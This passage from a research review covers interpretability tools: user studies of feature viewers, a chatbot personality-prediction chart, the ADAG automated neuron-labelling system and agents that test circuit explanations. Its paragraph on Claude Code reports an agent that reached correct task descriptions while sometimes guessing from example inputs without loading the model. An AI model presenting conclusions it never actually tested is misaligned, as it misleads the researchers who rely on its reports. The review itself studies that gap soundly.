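Twelve students who already knew about sparse autoencoders gave the tool average ratings of 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. The researchers also asked them to find the feature most relevant to negative emotions. They reported ratings and interviews, but not how many students found a suitable feature. The study is therefore good evidence that these students liked the tool, but it doesn't show how accurately they used it.

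#### Neural Transparency: predicting a chatbot's personality

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested a display for people who design their own chatbots. Eighty participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot based on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. About half then saw a circular chart of the chatbot's predicted traits, such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy. Each trait was represented by a direction in the model's internal states, from the average for responses that show the opposite trait to the average for responses that show the trait. The trait's score measured how far the model's internal state at the last token of the instructions pointed in that direction.

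People who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to use it again. They also trusted their chatbot more afterwards than the control group did (5.60 against 5.13), but this difference was only just statistically significant. The change in trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups.

There is no evidence that the chart improved participants' predictions. Both groups predicted the traits before anyone saw the chart, and the researchers didn't ask for new predictions afterwards, so they couldn't test whether accuracy had changed. The chart made no significant difference to how well participants thought they could predict unintended behaviour. The two groups also revised their instructions about equally often and ended up with similar chatbots. If the chart increases trust without improving predictions, it could make people overconfident.

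Participants' initial predictions differed on average from the chatbots' scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Participants expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the scores indicated. But the scores are predictions from the model's internal state, not measurements of what the chatbots said. In a check with artificial instructions, the intended strength of a trait explained 73–90% of the variation in its score for traits like empathy and formality, but only 34% for hallucination.

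### Automating the reading

Grouping and labelling features by hand limits how many graphs people can study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate both steps, starting from attribution graphs of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The system

1. measures how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output token;
2. groups neurons with similar input and output measurements;
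3. uses a language model to write several descriptions of each group;
4. uses a language model to predict the measurements from each description, and keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

If $a_{ij}$ is the similarity between two neurons' input measurements and $b_{ij}$ the similarity between their output measurements, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity on one prompt is

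$$S_{ij} = \frac{2\,a_{ij}\,b_{ij}}{a_{ij} + b_{ij}}$$

Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 get a combined score of 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. The lower score keeps neurons apart if they respond to the same words but have different effects. When the system formed 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% of pairs under a standard clustering method. The researchers still have to choose the number of groups.

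Arora and colleagues compared the machine's descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had assembled by hand for the question about Dallas. They scored the descriptions by the correlation between predicted and actual measurements. The expert and the machine scored almost the same for inputs (0.78 and 0.77), but the machine scored higher for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). However, the machine's score is the best of 20 attempts, and they describe no such selection for the expert. A language model also made the predictions, so the scores show how useful a description is to a language model, which may differ from how useful it is to a person.

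Interventions provide more direct evidence. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Disabling a group for capital cities made "Texas" the top answer. Both results fit the labels, but disabling most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers.

#### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent can go further and design experiments to test its labels, as in the June 2026 benchmark of partly artificial circuits from Khan and colleagues. Their agent, HyVE, can make up to three proposals for each component's role if its experiments contradict the earlier ones. The results depended on which language model powered it:

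| Model | Wrong role category | Wrong description of the whole task | Code that failed to run | Roles in a Llama 3 8B circuit: right, partly right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 37% | 48% | 6, 3, 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 25% | 7% | 8, 2, 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 17% | 20% | 1, 2, 7 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 33% | 75% | 38% | Not tested |

One of the five role categories covers 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing it would be wrong only 56% of the time. The agents did worse at describing a component's specific role in words, with average scores from 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1. These circuits had fewer than two components on average, and HyVE didn't have to find them.

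The three stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. Their problems came more often from experiments that tested only part of the proposed role, or from code that didn't work. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code runs failed.

The last column covers a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Nobody planted this circuit, so Khan and colleagues used their own interventions to assign reference roles to its ten components. Gemini often treated a component as a cause because the logit lens showed the answer in that component's output, even though disabling the component had little effect. Gemini had described whole tasks best on the artificial circuits, so a good benchmark score may not carry over to an ordinary model.

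A correct description doesn't prove that an agent has examined the circuit. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Using the same model, it described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did (77%). But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. It relied on observation alone in 12, and in four it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Anyone using such an agent should therefore check its experiments as well as its conclusions.

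### Using experts' corrections

Experts who read these labels will find mistakes, and their corrections could improve more than the labels they correct. Someone who notices that a "plants" feature also responds to factories can rewrite the description and save the factory text as a test for later versions. If experts repeatedly split a group that ADAG formed, developers could use those splits to adjust its similarity measure. If interventions keep failing for well-labelled features in one layer, the dictionary for that layer may need retraining. Since circuit-tracer already saves groups and labels in shareable links, researchers could collect corrections from many users, with their consent.

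None of these studies measures how much such corrections help. The ADAG study comes closest, because it scores human and machine descriptions of the same groups, but it doesn't test whether an expert can improve a machine's description. In a direct test, experts could correct a random half of the machine-written labels while the machine revises the other half with a similar amount of extra effort. Researchers would then use both sets of labels to predict the results of interventions on new prompts. Without the machine's revisions as a control, they couldn't tell whether any gain came from expertise or just from a second attempt.

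The test prompts and corrected labels would have to stay private until the test ended. Khan and colleagues left two indirect-object circuits out of their benchmark because language models may have memorized the published explanations. An agent trained on experts' published corrections could similarly repeat the right label without having worked it out by examining the model.
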